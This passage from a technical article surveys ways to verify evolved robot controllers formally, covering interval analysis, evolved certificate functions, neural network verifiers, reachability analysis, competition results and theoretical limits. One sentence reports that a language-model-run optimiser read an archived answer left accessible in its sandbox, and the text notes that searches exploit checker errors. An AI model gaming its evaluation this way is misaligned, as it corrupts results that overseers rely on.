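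The ordinary part of the fitness function rewarded closeness to the other robot over 1,000 time steps in each of 50 training cases. For the barrier, Johnson used interval analysis, which tracks the smallest and largest sideways movement that a program could produce, whatever the sensors read. The interval starts at (0, 0). It becomes (1, 1) after "move right", and (1, 2) after a further instruction, "move right if sensor 3 is active".

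A program passed if, whenever the robot was close to the barrier, the smallest possible movement was more than 5 units to the right. Passing tripled a program's fitness, and its fitness was multiplied by 1.8 if the smallest movement was between 0 and 5 units. The algorithm also carried the fittest passing program into the next generation, and it reported only passing programs as successful.

A good enough task score could outweigh the multiplier, just as it could outweigh a collision penalty, so the guarantee comes from the rule about which programs the algorithm may report. The analysis is also conservative, so its intervals can include movements the robot can't make. For example, if one statement moves the robot one unit right when a sensor is active and another does the same when the sensor is inactive, the robot always moves exactly one unit, but the analysis gives the interval (0, 2).

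Over six runs, programs that passed became more common until they were almost all the search explored. The best one scored 1,195,559 for staying close to the other robot, compared with 910,091 for a basic program Johnson wrote by hand. The constraint therefore did not stop evolution from finding a good program.

How much the final check proved depends on which positions count as "close" to the barrier. The barrier can advance only 5 units in a step, but 20 statements can move the robot 20 units to the left, so "close" has to include every position within 25 units. If it included only positions within 5 units, a robot 10 units away could drive into the barrier and its program would still pass.

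Johnson suggests model checking as another source for this part of the fitness. A model checker goes through all the states that a program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds on every path. This suits finite-state automata, because an automaton with ten modes and eight on/off sensors has only 2,560 combinations of mode and reading. A fitness function could award points for each property that holds, so a controller with four of five required properties would score higher than one with two. But a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a model checker cannot simply list all their values.

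### Certificate functions

A certificate function handles continuous states by giving each one a number. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, evolve such a function $V$ alongside the controller. The engineers first state three sets: the safe set $S$, which the system must not leave, the starting set $I$ and the goal set $O$. For a system whose state changes smoothly, the certificate has to meet three conditions:

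- **Start:** $V(s)\le 0$ for every state $s$ in $I$.
- **Boundary:** $V(s)>0$ for every state on the boundary of $S$.
- **Decrease:** $\dfrac{dV}{dt}\le-\gamma$, for some fixed $\gamma>0$, at every state in $S$ that is outside the goal and has $V(s)\le 0$.

Together these prove that the system reaches the goal without leaving the safe set first. $V$ starts at or below zero and can only fall until the system reaches the goal, so before then the system can't cross the boundary of the safe set, where $V$ is positive. $V$ can't keep falling at a rate of at least $\gamma$ forever, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a minimum. The system must therefore enter the goal.

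For example, suppose a robot on a straight track has position $x$ and moves according to

$$x'=x+u$$

where $x'$ is its velocity and $u$ is the controller's command. With no command, the robot drifts away from the centre ever faster. The safe set is $[-2,2]$, the starting set is $[-1,1]$ and the goal is $[-0.1,0.1]$. The search proposes the controller $u=-2x$ and the certificate $V(x)=x^2-1.5$.

The start condition holds because $V$ is at most $1-1.5=-0.5$ on the starting set. The boundary condition holds because $V=4-1.5=2.5$ at both ends of the safe set. With this controller the velocity is $x'=x-2x=-x$, so

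$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2x\,x'=-2x^2$$

The decrease condition applies outside the goal where $V\le0$, that is, where $0.1<|x|\le\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$. In that region $dV/dt$ is below $-0.02$, so the condition holds with $\gamma=0.02$. This completes the proof for every starting position between −1 and 1.

The certificate also gives an upper bound on the robot's travel time. $V$ starts at −0.5 or lower and is −1.49 at the edge of the goal, so it falls by at most 0.99. Since it falls by at least 0.02 per second, the robot reaches the goal within 49.5 seconds. The robot actually takes at most 2.3 seconds, so a valid proof can give a very loose bound.

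The controller and certificate have to suit each other. With the same controller but $V=x^2-0.5$, the robot behaves exactly as before, but this certificate does not prove it safe because $V(1)=0.5$ violates the start condition. The controller $u=-x$ cancels the drift and holds the robot still wherever it starts. The robot never leaves the safe set, but the controller fails the decrease condition because $V$ stays constant.

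Other certificates prove only safety. Edwards and colleagues define a barrier certificate, which has to decrease only where its value is exactly zero. In the example, that means checking only $x=\pm1.22$, where $dV/dt=-3$, instead of the whole region outside the goal. However, a robot with this certificate could wander around the safe set forever without doing its job.

### How the search finds both formulas

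Verdier and Mazo use genetic programming to evolve the two formulas as a pair. A grammar defines which pieces may appear, such as constants, variables, sums and products. Crossover swaps matching pieces between two pairs, and mutation replaces a piece with a new random one. In every generation, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES also tunes the numbers in each pair.

The fitness function has two parts for each condition. One part tests the condition on a finite sample of states:

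$$F_{\text{samp}}=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{e_1^2+\dots+e_p^2}}$$

Here $e_k$ is the amount by which sample state $k$ violates the condition, or zero if it does not. The other part, $F_{\text{SMT}}$, is 1 if the solver proves the condition over the whole set and 0 otherwise. The solver runs only on pairs with a perfect sample score, which saves time.

In the example, suppose the search proposes $V=x^2-0.5$ when the sample for the start condition contains only $x=0$ and $x=0.5$. Both values of $V$ are negative, so the sample score is 1 and the solver checks the whole starting set. It might return $x=0.9$, where $V=0.31$. Adding that state to the sample lowers the score to $1/1.31\approx0.76$. The evolution strategy can restore the score by changing the certificate to $x^2-0.81$, but the solver then finds a violation closer to $x=1$. The counterexamples push the subtracted constant towards 1 or more,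 where the start condition holds on the whole starting set.

The general method also covers systems that switch suddenly between modes, which brings the number of conditions to six. The total fitness is

$$F=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_i\,(F_{\text{samp},i}+F_{\text{SMT},i})$$

The weight $w_1$ is 1. Each later weight is 1 if all earlier conditions have perfect sample scores and 0 otherwise, so the search gets the certificate's basic shape right before it works on the decrease condition.

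$F$ reaches 1 only when the solver has proved every condition. Because the fitness function includes the proof, a perfect score guarantees safety within the model, but a score of even 0.99 provides no guarantee.

### Results on small systems

In their baseline tests, Verdier and Mazo fixed the form of both formulas and evolved only the numbers. They tried two kinds of control. A continuous controller responds to the current state at every instant. A sampled controller reads the state at intervals of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds and holds its command in between, as a robot's computer does. The table gives average times over ten runs on 14 processor cores:

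| System | State variables | Continuous control | Sampled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 3.6 s | 50 s |
| Second-order polynomial | 2 | 7.9 s | 107 s |
| Third-order polynomial | 3 | 13.5 s | No result (solver timed out) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 33.6 s | No result in 200 rounds |
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | 12.3 s | 179 s |

Sampling makes the proof harder because the model has to include a timer and the last reading of each variable as well as the current state. The third-order system then has seven variables instead of three, and the solver exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate in a generation. For comparison, Beer's evolved agent had 16 variables.

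Evolving the structure of the formulas took longer and failed more often. Three of ten runs found a solution for an electronic voltage converter with two state variables, after 104, 115 and 151 generations of about 20 seconds each. Verdier and Mazo had helped the search by supplying part of the certificate and deriving the controller from it.

They let the controller's structure vary more freely in a three-variable problem closely related to steering a wheeled robot that can't move sideways. Seven of ten runs succeeded, taking 20 minutes on average. No continuous feedback controller can make this system settle exactly at a chosen point, a known mathematical result that might suggest a continuous formula would fail here too. But the goal was a region, not a point, and one run found a continuous polynomial controller that reached it. Its certificate was

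$$V=-5.3754+0.3457s_1^2+0.2184s_2^2+21.6876s_3^2$$

The start and boundary conditions are easy to check by hand. In the starting set, $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie between −3 and 3 and $s_3$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and $V$ is about −0.08 at the corners. The safe set extends to 5 in each direction, and the lowest value of $V$ on its boundary is about 0.08. The decrease condition requires the solver because it involves the controller and has to be checked throughout a three-dimensional region.

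An earlier version had a better success rate on an easier task. In *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2018) gave the controller a fixed set of commands and evolved only the certificate used to choose between them. On five systems with two or three variables, 49 of 50 runs found a solution within 50 generations. When they also evolved the commands for the pendulum on a cart, ten runs took an average of 268 seconds.

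All of these are small problems. The method produces a short formula, whereas methods that divide the states into cells produce large tables. For the sampled pendulum on a cart, Verdier and Mazo compare their computing time of 179 seconds with a published 400 seconds for a controller with 26,340 cells. They consider any general conclusion about computing time speculative, because that time depends heavily on the system, the grammar and the settings.

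### Failed searches and inconclusive checks

The search may find nothing even if a solution exists, because the grammar leaves out the formulas it needs or the algorithm runs out of generations. Seven of the ten voltage-converter runs found nothing, although the other three showed that a solution existed. A failed search therefore leaves the engineers without a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the task is impossible.

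A solver can also fail to confirm a condition that is true. Verdier and Mazo use dReal, which works to a numerical tolerance $\delta$ because no procedure can settle every nonlinear inequality of this kind exactly. It either proves that no violation exists or reports that one would exist if the inequalities were loosened by $\delta$. Suppose the highest value of $V$ on the starting set is −0.0005 and the tolerance is 0.001. The start condition holds, but some states are within the tolerance of violating it, so dReal may report a possible violation.

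The tolerance can therefore make the engineers miss a valid proof, but it cannot cause a false condition to be proved. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats such a report as inconclusive for the same reason. Verdier and Mazo reduce the problem by having the sample score require a margin at least as large as the tolerance. The proof still depends on the solver's software being correct.

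The certificate also stops applying once the system reaches the goal, so the system could then leave the goal and even the safe set. Ruling that out requires further conditions, which Verdier and Mazo checked separately. In the 2018 experiments, they could confirm these conditions for only 19 of the 49 solutions. The other 30 may still stay in the goal, but a robot that must remain somewhere safe after finishing its task needs the stronger proof.

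### Using the proof as the fitness function

Some advocates of formal verification propose making it the main fitness function. If checking is fast, it could provide feedback on a controller's whole range of behaviour in less time than one simulated trial takes. Other people can also recheck a finished proof without trusting the search that found it.

Like a hard constraint, a proof that only passes or fails can stall the search, because most random candidates fail. This happened when Jain and colleagues used CMA-ES to evolve a spacecraft docking controller together with its certificate. Almost every new candidate lacked a valid certificate, so the scores gave the search no direction and it stopped early. Restarting the search with much smaller steps helped.

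Their own method scores how much a candidate can prove. The task was the last metre or so of an approach, with a speed limit that tightened near the target. The certificate shows that $V$ shrinks by at least a factor $\rho$ in every one-second step, so after $n$ steps

$$V(z_n)\le\rho^{\,n}\,V(z_0)$$

where $z_n$ is the spacecraft's position and velocity after $n$ steps. From this the checker calculates a number of steps $N$ by which the spacecraft is certain to be within 2 cm of the target and moving at no more than 2 cm per second. A lower $N$ is a better score. In one typical result $\rho$ was 0.772 and $N$ was 38.

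Jain and colleagues also tested whether the check has to happen during the search. They ran a search using ordinary random mutation 20 times and ranked the candidates by simulated cost. Of the 560 designs in the initial populations, 144 had valid certificates. None of the 10,120 new designs had one when selection ignored certificates, compared with 515 of 10,120 when selection reserved half the surviving places for certified designs.

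They then looked for new certificates for the controllers produced by the search that had ignored certificates. Of the 9,399 controllers that passed a basic stability test, they found certificates for only two. This is good evidence that engineers should not count on selecting for performance first and finding a proof later. However, the evidence comes from one docking problem and a restricted family of certificates, and the searches started with certified designs to preserve. The controllers without certificates may still have been safe.

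The choice of score still mattered with the check in place. Ranking by simulated cost gave a median $N$ of 344 steps, while ranking by $N$ gave 152. When a language model wrote roughly one in eight of the proposals, the median fell to about 38 with the two best models. Without a language model, the strongest standard method reached 52, and a method that optimised the certificate for this objective reached 40. In a different task, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, a hand-tuned controller beat the median of every search method.

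Search algorithms exploit errors in simulators, so they might exploit errors in a checker too. Jain and colleagues check the docking certificates in exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. They also recheck the best designs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A separate audit rejects proofs with unfinished steps or unapproved assumptions. The researchers have reason to distrust the search, because in one of their experiments an optimiser run by a language model read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible.

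Cao and colleagues use a language model to propose every candidate instead of evolving a population. Solvers check each condition and return counterexamples, and a second language model tries to write a Lean proof for any condition the solvers leave unresolved. *BarrierBench* (2025) had already given language models the task of designing a controller and its certificate together.

The system verified 81 of 105 problems, 17 percentage points more than a single attempt without feedback. Solvers alone could not fully verify 22 of those 81 certificates. In one case, a condition contained a cosine and unbounded variables, and the only suitable solver timed out. The language model's first two Lean proofs contained errors, but the third was valid.

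Cao and colleagues also criticise the field's usual test problems, most of which have few variables and polynomial equations because solvers can handle those. Even after they added harder problems, only 25 of their 105 had five or more variables. High success rates on such problems are weak evidence that the methods would work for robots with many joints or large recurrent controllers.

### What a valid proof leaves out

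A proof covers only the dynamics in the model, so a correct proof does not guarantee that the real robot is safe. In the track example, if the robot actually drifts two and a half times as fast as the model assumes, its dynamics are $x'=2.5x+u$. The same controller then gives $x'=0.5x$, and the robot leaves the safe set from every starting position except the exact centre.

Engineers can include a limited amount of error in the model. If an unknown push $d$ of up to 0.05 acts on the robot, so that $x'=-x+d$, then

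$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2x^2+2xd\le-2x^2+0.1|x|$$

This is at most −0.01 everywhere the decrease condition applies, so the proof still works with $\gamma=0.01$. With pushes of up to 0.1, the proof fails at the edge of the goal. Verdier and Mazo added a bounded disturbance to the pendulum on a cart in the same way, and the average search time rose from 12 seconds to 24. Somebody still has to measure the real disturbances and show that they stay within the bound.

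Jain and colleagues proved a stronger result of this type for a spacecraft that pursues a moving target. Their theorem holds however the target manoeuvres, provided its thrust stays below a stated limit. But the model places no limit on the pursuer's thrust, whereas a real spacecraft's thrust is limited.

A safety certificate depends on the stated sets of starting and unsafe states as much as on the dynamics. When Jain and colleagues tightened the speed limit in the docking task or moved the starting positions a quarter further out, none of the finished designs from the best methods still had a valid certificate. A controller that changes after release also needs a new check, because its old certificate may no longer hold.

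A proof also covers only the properties someone chose to state. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that control a steel-rolling mill. An audit after the search proved key safety properties for all 174 programs. The best-scoring program nevertheless stalled under some operating conditions not used in the search, and neither its score nor the proved properties had revealed this. A requirement to reach a goal, like the one Verdier and Mazo's decrease condition proves, would have addressed the stalling.

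The same program also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 simulated test cases, compared with four times for a simple program written by hand. The audit's rules covered the program's commands, not the resulting forces, so exceeding these limits did not violate them.

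## Verifying an evolved neural network after selection

Many evolved controllers are finished neural networks with no certificate. Engineers can still give such a network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. The verifier works from the network's weights and connections, so the method is the same whether evolution or gradient training produced them. Most verification research concerns networks trained by other methods, but its results also apply to evolved networks of the same form.

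A sound verifier also avoids the winner's curse, because it never passes a candidate that violates the property, no matter how many candidates it checks. But it may fail to prove a property that holds.

### One decision and the whole loop

Some properties concern a single decision. For example, engineers might require that a robot never drives forwards when its front sensor detects something within 10 cm. A verifier can check this from the network alone. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) mentions about 50 such safety properties that researchers have verified for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. One is that the network gives no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

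Two aircraft could still collide even if all these properties held, because a collision results from a series of decisions and from how the aircraft respond to them. Ruling out a collision requires proving a property of the whole loop, which includes the network, the machine it controls and the surroundings. Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions* describes a study that checked the whole loop for an early ACAS Xu prototype from all possible initial conditions and found edge cases in which the system did not work as intended.

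The result of a whole-loop check also depends on assumptions about everything outside the network. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes a task in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend as another aircraft approaches. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. The tool CORA proves that the aircraft avoid a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the same networks fail if the pilot always chooses the least favourable one.

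### Bounding a network's output

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output sets a robot's speed, and the safety property is that the speed never exceeds 1.5.

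The quickest method, interval bounds, replaces every number with a range, as Johnson's analysis of evolved programs did. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the speed limit, but the limit holds because the network computes $|x_1-x_2|$, which never exceeds 1.

The interval calculation is too pessimistic because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once. The first outputs 1 only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and the second only when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem. When a variable appears several times in a calculation, interval analysis treats each appearance as a separate variable.

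Linear bounds reduce the problem by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le (z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$f\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

The inputs cancel, so the bound is exact here. In larger networks some error usually remains.

Another remedy is to cut both input ranges in half, which divides the possible inputs into four squares. If both inputs are in the same half, they differ by at most 0.5, so each neuron outputs at most 0.5 and the sum is at most 1. If they are in different halves, one neuron always outputs zero and the other outputs at most 1. Interval bounds on the four squares therefore prove that the speed never exceeds 1.

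An exact search instead splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. In each case the network is a linear formula, so linear programming can find its maximum exactly. When $x_1>x_2$, only the first neuron is on and the output is $x_1-x_2$, with a maximum of 1. The maximum is also 1 when $x_1<x_2$, and the output is zero when the inputs are equal.

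Each additional neuron doubles the number of on/off combinations, so 50 neurons have about $10^{15}$, but most of these may be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 50 lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, each with a single combination. Bounds on a neuron's input can also show that it stays on or stays off throughout the input range, so the search need not check both cases.

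### Following the robot through time

A verifier can check the whole loop with reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands that the network could give, and calculates a set containing every state the robot could reach by the next decision. It then repeats the process from that new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the property holds for every initial state considered, throughout the period covered. The calculated sets usually include some states that the robot cannot reach, and this error can grow at every step.

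The robot on a straight track from the previous section shows how quickly that can happen. Its velocity is $x+u$ and its controller gives $u=-2x$. In steps of 0.1 seconds, its position changes approximately as follows:

$$x_{\text{next}}=x+0.1\,(x+u)=0.9x$$

A robot that starts between −1 and 1 therefore moves steadily towards the centre. But an interval calculation that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent adds 0.2 for the command to 1.1 for the drift, giving a range of ±1.3 after one step. After three steps the range is about ±2.2, beyond the safe limit of 2, and after ten it is about ±13.8, although the robot is within 0.35 of the centre by then.

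In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) explain that calculating bounds for several steps at once makes them tighter but takes more computation. In the track example, the formula for ten steps is $0.9^{10}x$, which gives the correct range of ±0.35. It also helps to divide the starting positions into smaller intervals. If the verifier starts with 20 intervals, each 0.1 wide, they grow to about 1.4 wide in ten steps but never leave the safe set.

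### An evolutionary search that measured violations

A verifier can also help choose between candidates during the search. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on simulated robots that had to do a task while avoiding hazards. Reinforcement learning trained the main network, and from time to time an evolutionary step made mutated copies of it, with smaller changes to the weights that most affected its actions in recorded unsafe states.

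The algorithm ran the copies in simulation and kept those that earned at least as much reward as the original with no higher cost, where the cost measured unsafe behaviour. From these and the original it chose the network with the lowest violation rate:

$$v=\frac{|X_{\text{unsafe}}|}{|X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs that a property covers, and $X_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the subset of $X$ where the network chooses a forbidden action. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, this measure distinguishes a network that breaks a rule on 2% of the inputs from one that breaks it on 40%.

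Marchesini and colleagues wrote three properties. If a hazard is too close in front, the robot must turn or back away. If hazards are too close in front and on the right, it must turn left or back away. The third property is the same as the second with left and right swapped. The three properties covered about 98.7% of the unsafe states the robots visited.

The tests used six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, with ten independent runs of each. The combined method earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, with a much lower cost. Its final cost was similar to that of the method that most reliably enforced a cost limit, though that method often learned to stand still or drive in circles. In one task, Marchesini and colleagues also tried choosing the copy with the lowest cost and ignoring the violation rate. This improved on ordinary reinforcement learning,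 but less than the full method did.

A formal verifier was too slow to use inside the search because it would have raised the training time in one task from a couple of hours to more than 48. Marchesini and colleagues instead ran the network on a sample of inputs and estimated its output range from the smallest and largest outputs. With 60 samples, the estimated violation rate was within 0.5% of the formal result, and the check was over 73 times faster. The article plots the violation rates from an illustrative training run but does not include a table of final rates for each task.

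The experiment therefore gives evidence that the search found safer behaviour, but it does not prove that any of the final controllers is safe. Interval bounds may be wider than a network's true output range but always contain it, whereas sampling can miss part of the range. In the two-neuron network, the inputs (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.4) give outputs of 0.3 and 0.5, but the output can reach 1. Sampling every possible combination of readings would give the exact range, but eight sensors with 100 levels each have $10^{16}$ combinations. Even a formal proof of the three properties would cover only single decisions, and a robot that always turns away from a hazard can still hit it by turning too late.

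### A gliding drone with eleven hidden neurons

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify both kinds of property for one small network. The network controls a simulated drone a few centimetres across, which glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. It has six inputs and hidden layers of six, four and one neurons. Kessler and colleagues trained it to copy a hand-tuned controller that followed a straight line downwards.

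The goal was to prove that, from any start, the drone would eventually come close to the line and stay there. No available tool could check this directly. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, does not handle the equations of flight, and CORA does not handle unlimited time. The problem was therefore split into checks on properties of single decisions and a reachability check over 20 seconds.

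One single-decision property required the network to pitch the drone down whenever it was more than a certain distance above the line. Marabou proved this only for distances of at least 46 units. Adversarial training, which adds the worst small changes to the training inputs, reduced the distance to 30, and another training method reduced it to 27. For the corresponding property, pitching up when below the line, the distance was 42 for every network. The horizontal positions in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42, and Kessler and colleagues consider such loose guarantees useless in practice. The property may also have been stricter than necessary, because it covered every combination of inputs within the training ranges, including some that might never occur in flight.

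The reachability check was more useful. CORA proved that the adversarially trained network would bring the drone within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but it could not prove this for the ordinary network. Adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, since one network may have copied the original controller more closely. The proof also covers only starting heights between 1.43 and 4.29, with the other five state variables fixed at single values. Allowing several of them to vary made the calculated reachable sets grow uncontrollably.

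Some of these calculations took more than eight hours, even though the network was tiny. The main difficulty was the aerodynamics, whose equations contain many nonlinear terms. Kessler and colleagues had to simplify the equations, divide the starting heights into smaller ranges and calculate the motion in steps of 0.01 seconds. A proof about simplified equations also needs checking against the real machine. In *Case Study* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues did this with a small racing car.

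### What current tools can verify

The 2026 competition gives a broader picture. It had 12 tasks and four tools, which all ran on the same hardware. The table shows six results from three of the tools, with times in seconds:

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
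| Drive a wheeled vehicle to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Drive past an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Drive past an obstacle, set-based training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

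No network in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no system had more than 12 state variables. Nath and colleagues similarly limit verification of the whole control loop to networks of a few hundred neurons. Tools can handle larger networks if they check only single decisions. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as trained by reinforcement learning or copied from other controllers, not evolved.

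Many evolved networks have few enough neurons to verify, but the number of neurons is a poor guide to how difficult verification will be. The spacecraft has only four state variables and simple dynamics, but its speed limit is a nonlinear condition on those variables, because both the speed and the distance from the target are square roots of sums of squares. None of the tools could prove that the spacecraft keeps to the limit with the original ranges of starting velocities. JuliaReach succeeded only after those ranges were halved.

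Frequent decisions can also make the errors build up. In a pole-balancing task, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved success only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting region.

The competition networks are all feedforward, but many evolved controllers are recurrent, so their remembered values count as additional state variables. Beer's small agent had 16 state variables in all, more than any system in the competition. Some tools do support recurrent networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes one, NNV, which can calculate the possible outputs of several kinds of network.

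The tools have mostly improved in speed from one year to the next. Those that returned in 2026 proved and disproved almost the same cases as in 2025. JuliaReach sped up the most, cutting one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The two obstacle-avoidance networks in the table have the same structure, but CORA verified one about 180 times faster because it was trained on sets of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network using individual states, whereas set-based training uses a set of nearby states at each update. A network trained this way tends to respond similarly to similar inputs, so the calculated sets grow more slowly. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 pieces for the ordinary network but only 25 for the set-trained one.

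Certified training goes further by making the proof part of the training objective. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, together with a proof of contraction, meaning that the system's paths move closer together over time. Training took less than ten minutes. Verdier and Mazo's controllers similarly came with evolved certificate functions.

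Part of the improvement came from rewriting the condition that the verifier checks. In a one-variable example, the proof required that a quantity never be positive. Interval bounds on the usual formula gave a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which was inconclusive because it includes positive values. An algebraically equivalent formula that handled the repeated variable more carefully gave a range of −5 to 0, which completed the proof.

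The contraction proof applies only while the quadrotor stays within the region that the verifier checked. It doesn't show that the quadrotor will stay there or that it will avoid obstacles, which would need separate proofs.

An evolutionary algorithm could also reward networks for having tight bounds, since it needs only a score, not a gradient. That may work better than verifying only the winner, since Jain and colleagues found very few certificates when they searched for them after selection. For planners with millions of parameters, Nath and colleagues instead verify a small network of at most 100 neurons that follows the planner's routes.

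### Theoretical limits

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete. This result applies to feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and to properties defined by linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. The task is to determine whether any permitted input violates the property. If a violation exists, linear programming can confirm it quickly given the correct on/off state of every neuron, but no known method finds those states quickly in every case.

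The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy $m$ conditions, each of the form "A or not B or C". Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each value, and two outputs:

$$y_1=\sum_i\big(x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big),\qquad y_2=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_{j1}-q_{j2}-q_{j3})\big)$$

The first output, $y_1$, is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. In the second output, $y_2$, each $q$ is an input $x_i$, or $1-x_i$ where the puzzle uses "not", so $y_2$ counts the satisfied conditions. If the forbidden event is $y_1=0$ and $y_2=m$, a counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular evolved network may still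 be easy to verify.

Recurrent networks can be harder still to verify. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that an idealised recurrent network can carry out any computation, given unlimited running time and exact values with unlimited digits. One neuron can then store a list of any length as the digits of a fraction. To add a 5 to the front of the list 2, 7, stored as 0.27, the network divides by ten and adds 0.5, which gives 0.527. Determining whether such a network will ever turn on a motor can be equivalent to determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

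A similar limit applies to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, such as a robot that changes from walking to climbing. Whether a hybrid system can ever reach a given state is undecidable in general when time is unlimited and values are exact, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. The problem is undecidable even if every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode, although it is decidable for some more restricted classes. Engineers may still find a proof for a particular robot.

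Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so the idealised results do not apply to them directly. If the model of the environment is also finite, a verifier could in principle check every state. But a recurrent controller with ten remembered values of 32 bits each has up to $2^{320}$ internal states, or about $10^{96}$, which is far too many to check individually.

Limiting the time can also make the question decidable. A verifier can unroll a recurrent network into a larger feedforward network, with one copy of the original for each decision. For a controller with 50 neurons that makes five decisions per second, one minute requires 300 copies and 15,000 neurons. If the model of the robot and its surroundings also advances in fixed time steps and is piecewise linear, an exact search will always finish. If the model contains sines or other smooth nonlinear functions, engineers usually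 have to accept bounds or a numerical tolerance, as with the solver dReal.

### The property someone has to write

Every proof depends on the property engineers give the verifier. The competition includes two controllers for a double pendulum, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the less robust controller and found a counterexample for the more robust one. But the more robust controller had to keep the pendulum's angles and speeds within tighter limits, so these results don't show which controller is safer.

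Writing the right property can be difficult even for experts. Marchesini and colleagues did not use the violation measure in one of their six tasks, which used a robot called Doggo, because its properties were hard to write without knowing how the robot moved. They also warn that a wrongly written property can lead to undesired behaviour.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, removes ambiguity but not mistakes. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use the example of an office robot that must never visit the conference room while it is occupied. With the symbol $\Box$ for "at every moment", this is

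$$\Box\,(\text{occupied}\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{inside})$$

Without the brackets, the requirement usually means "if the room is occupied at every moment, the robot is not inside at the start". Any robot meets that requirement if the room is ever empty, so a verifier could correctly prove it for a robot that enters the room during every meeting.

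## Controllers that go on evolving after release

A verifier proves a property of one network with one set of weights. Some robots keep evolving their controllers after release to adapt to worn parts or new surroundings, and each mutation produces a controller that nobody has verified. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, safety claims apply to specific controllers, robot bodies and operating conditions, so every update raises the question of which checks to repeat.

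A small mutation can invalidate a safety guarantee. The robot on the straight track has velocity $x+u$. With the controller $u=-1.1x$, its velocity is $-0.1x$, so the robot always drifts back towards the centre. If a mutation changes −1.1 to −0.9, the velocity becomes $+0.1x$, and a robot that starts at position 1 passes the safe limit of 2 after about seven seconds.

The risk also builds up over a line of descent. If each accepted mutation has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, there is a 63% chance that 100 accepted mutations will introduce at least one fault.

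### Evolution on a physical robot

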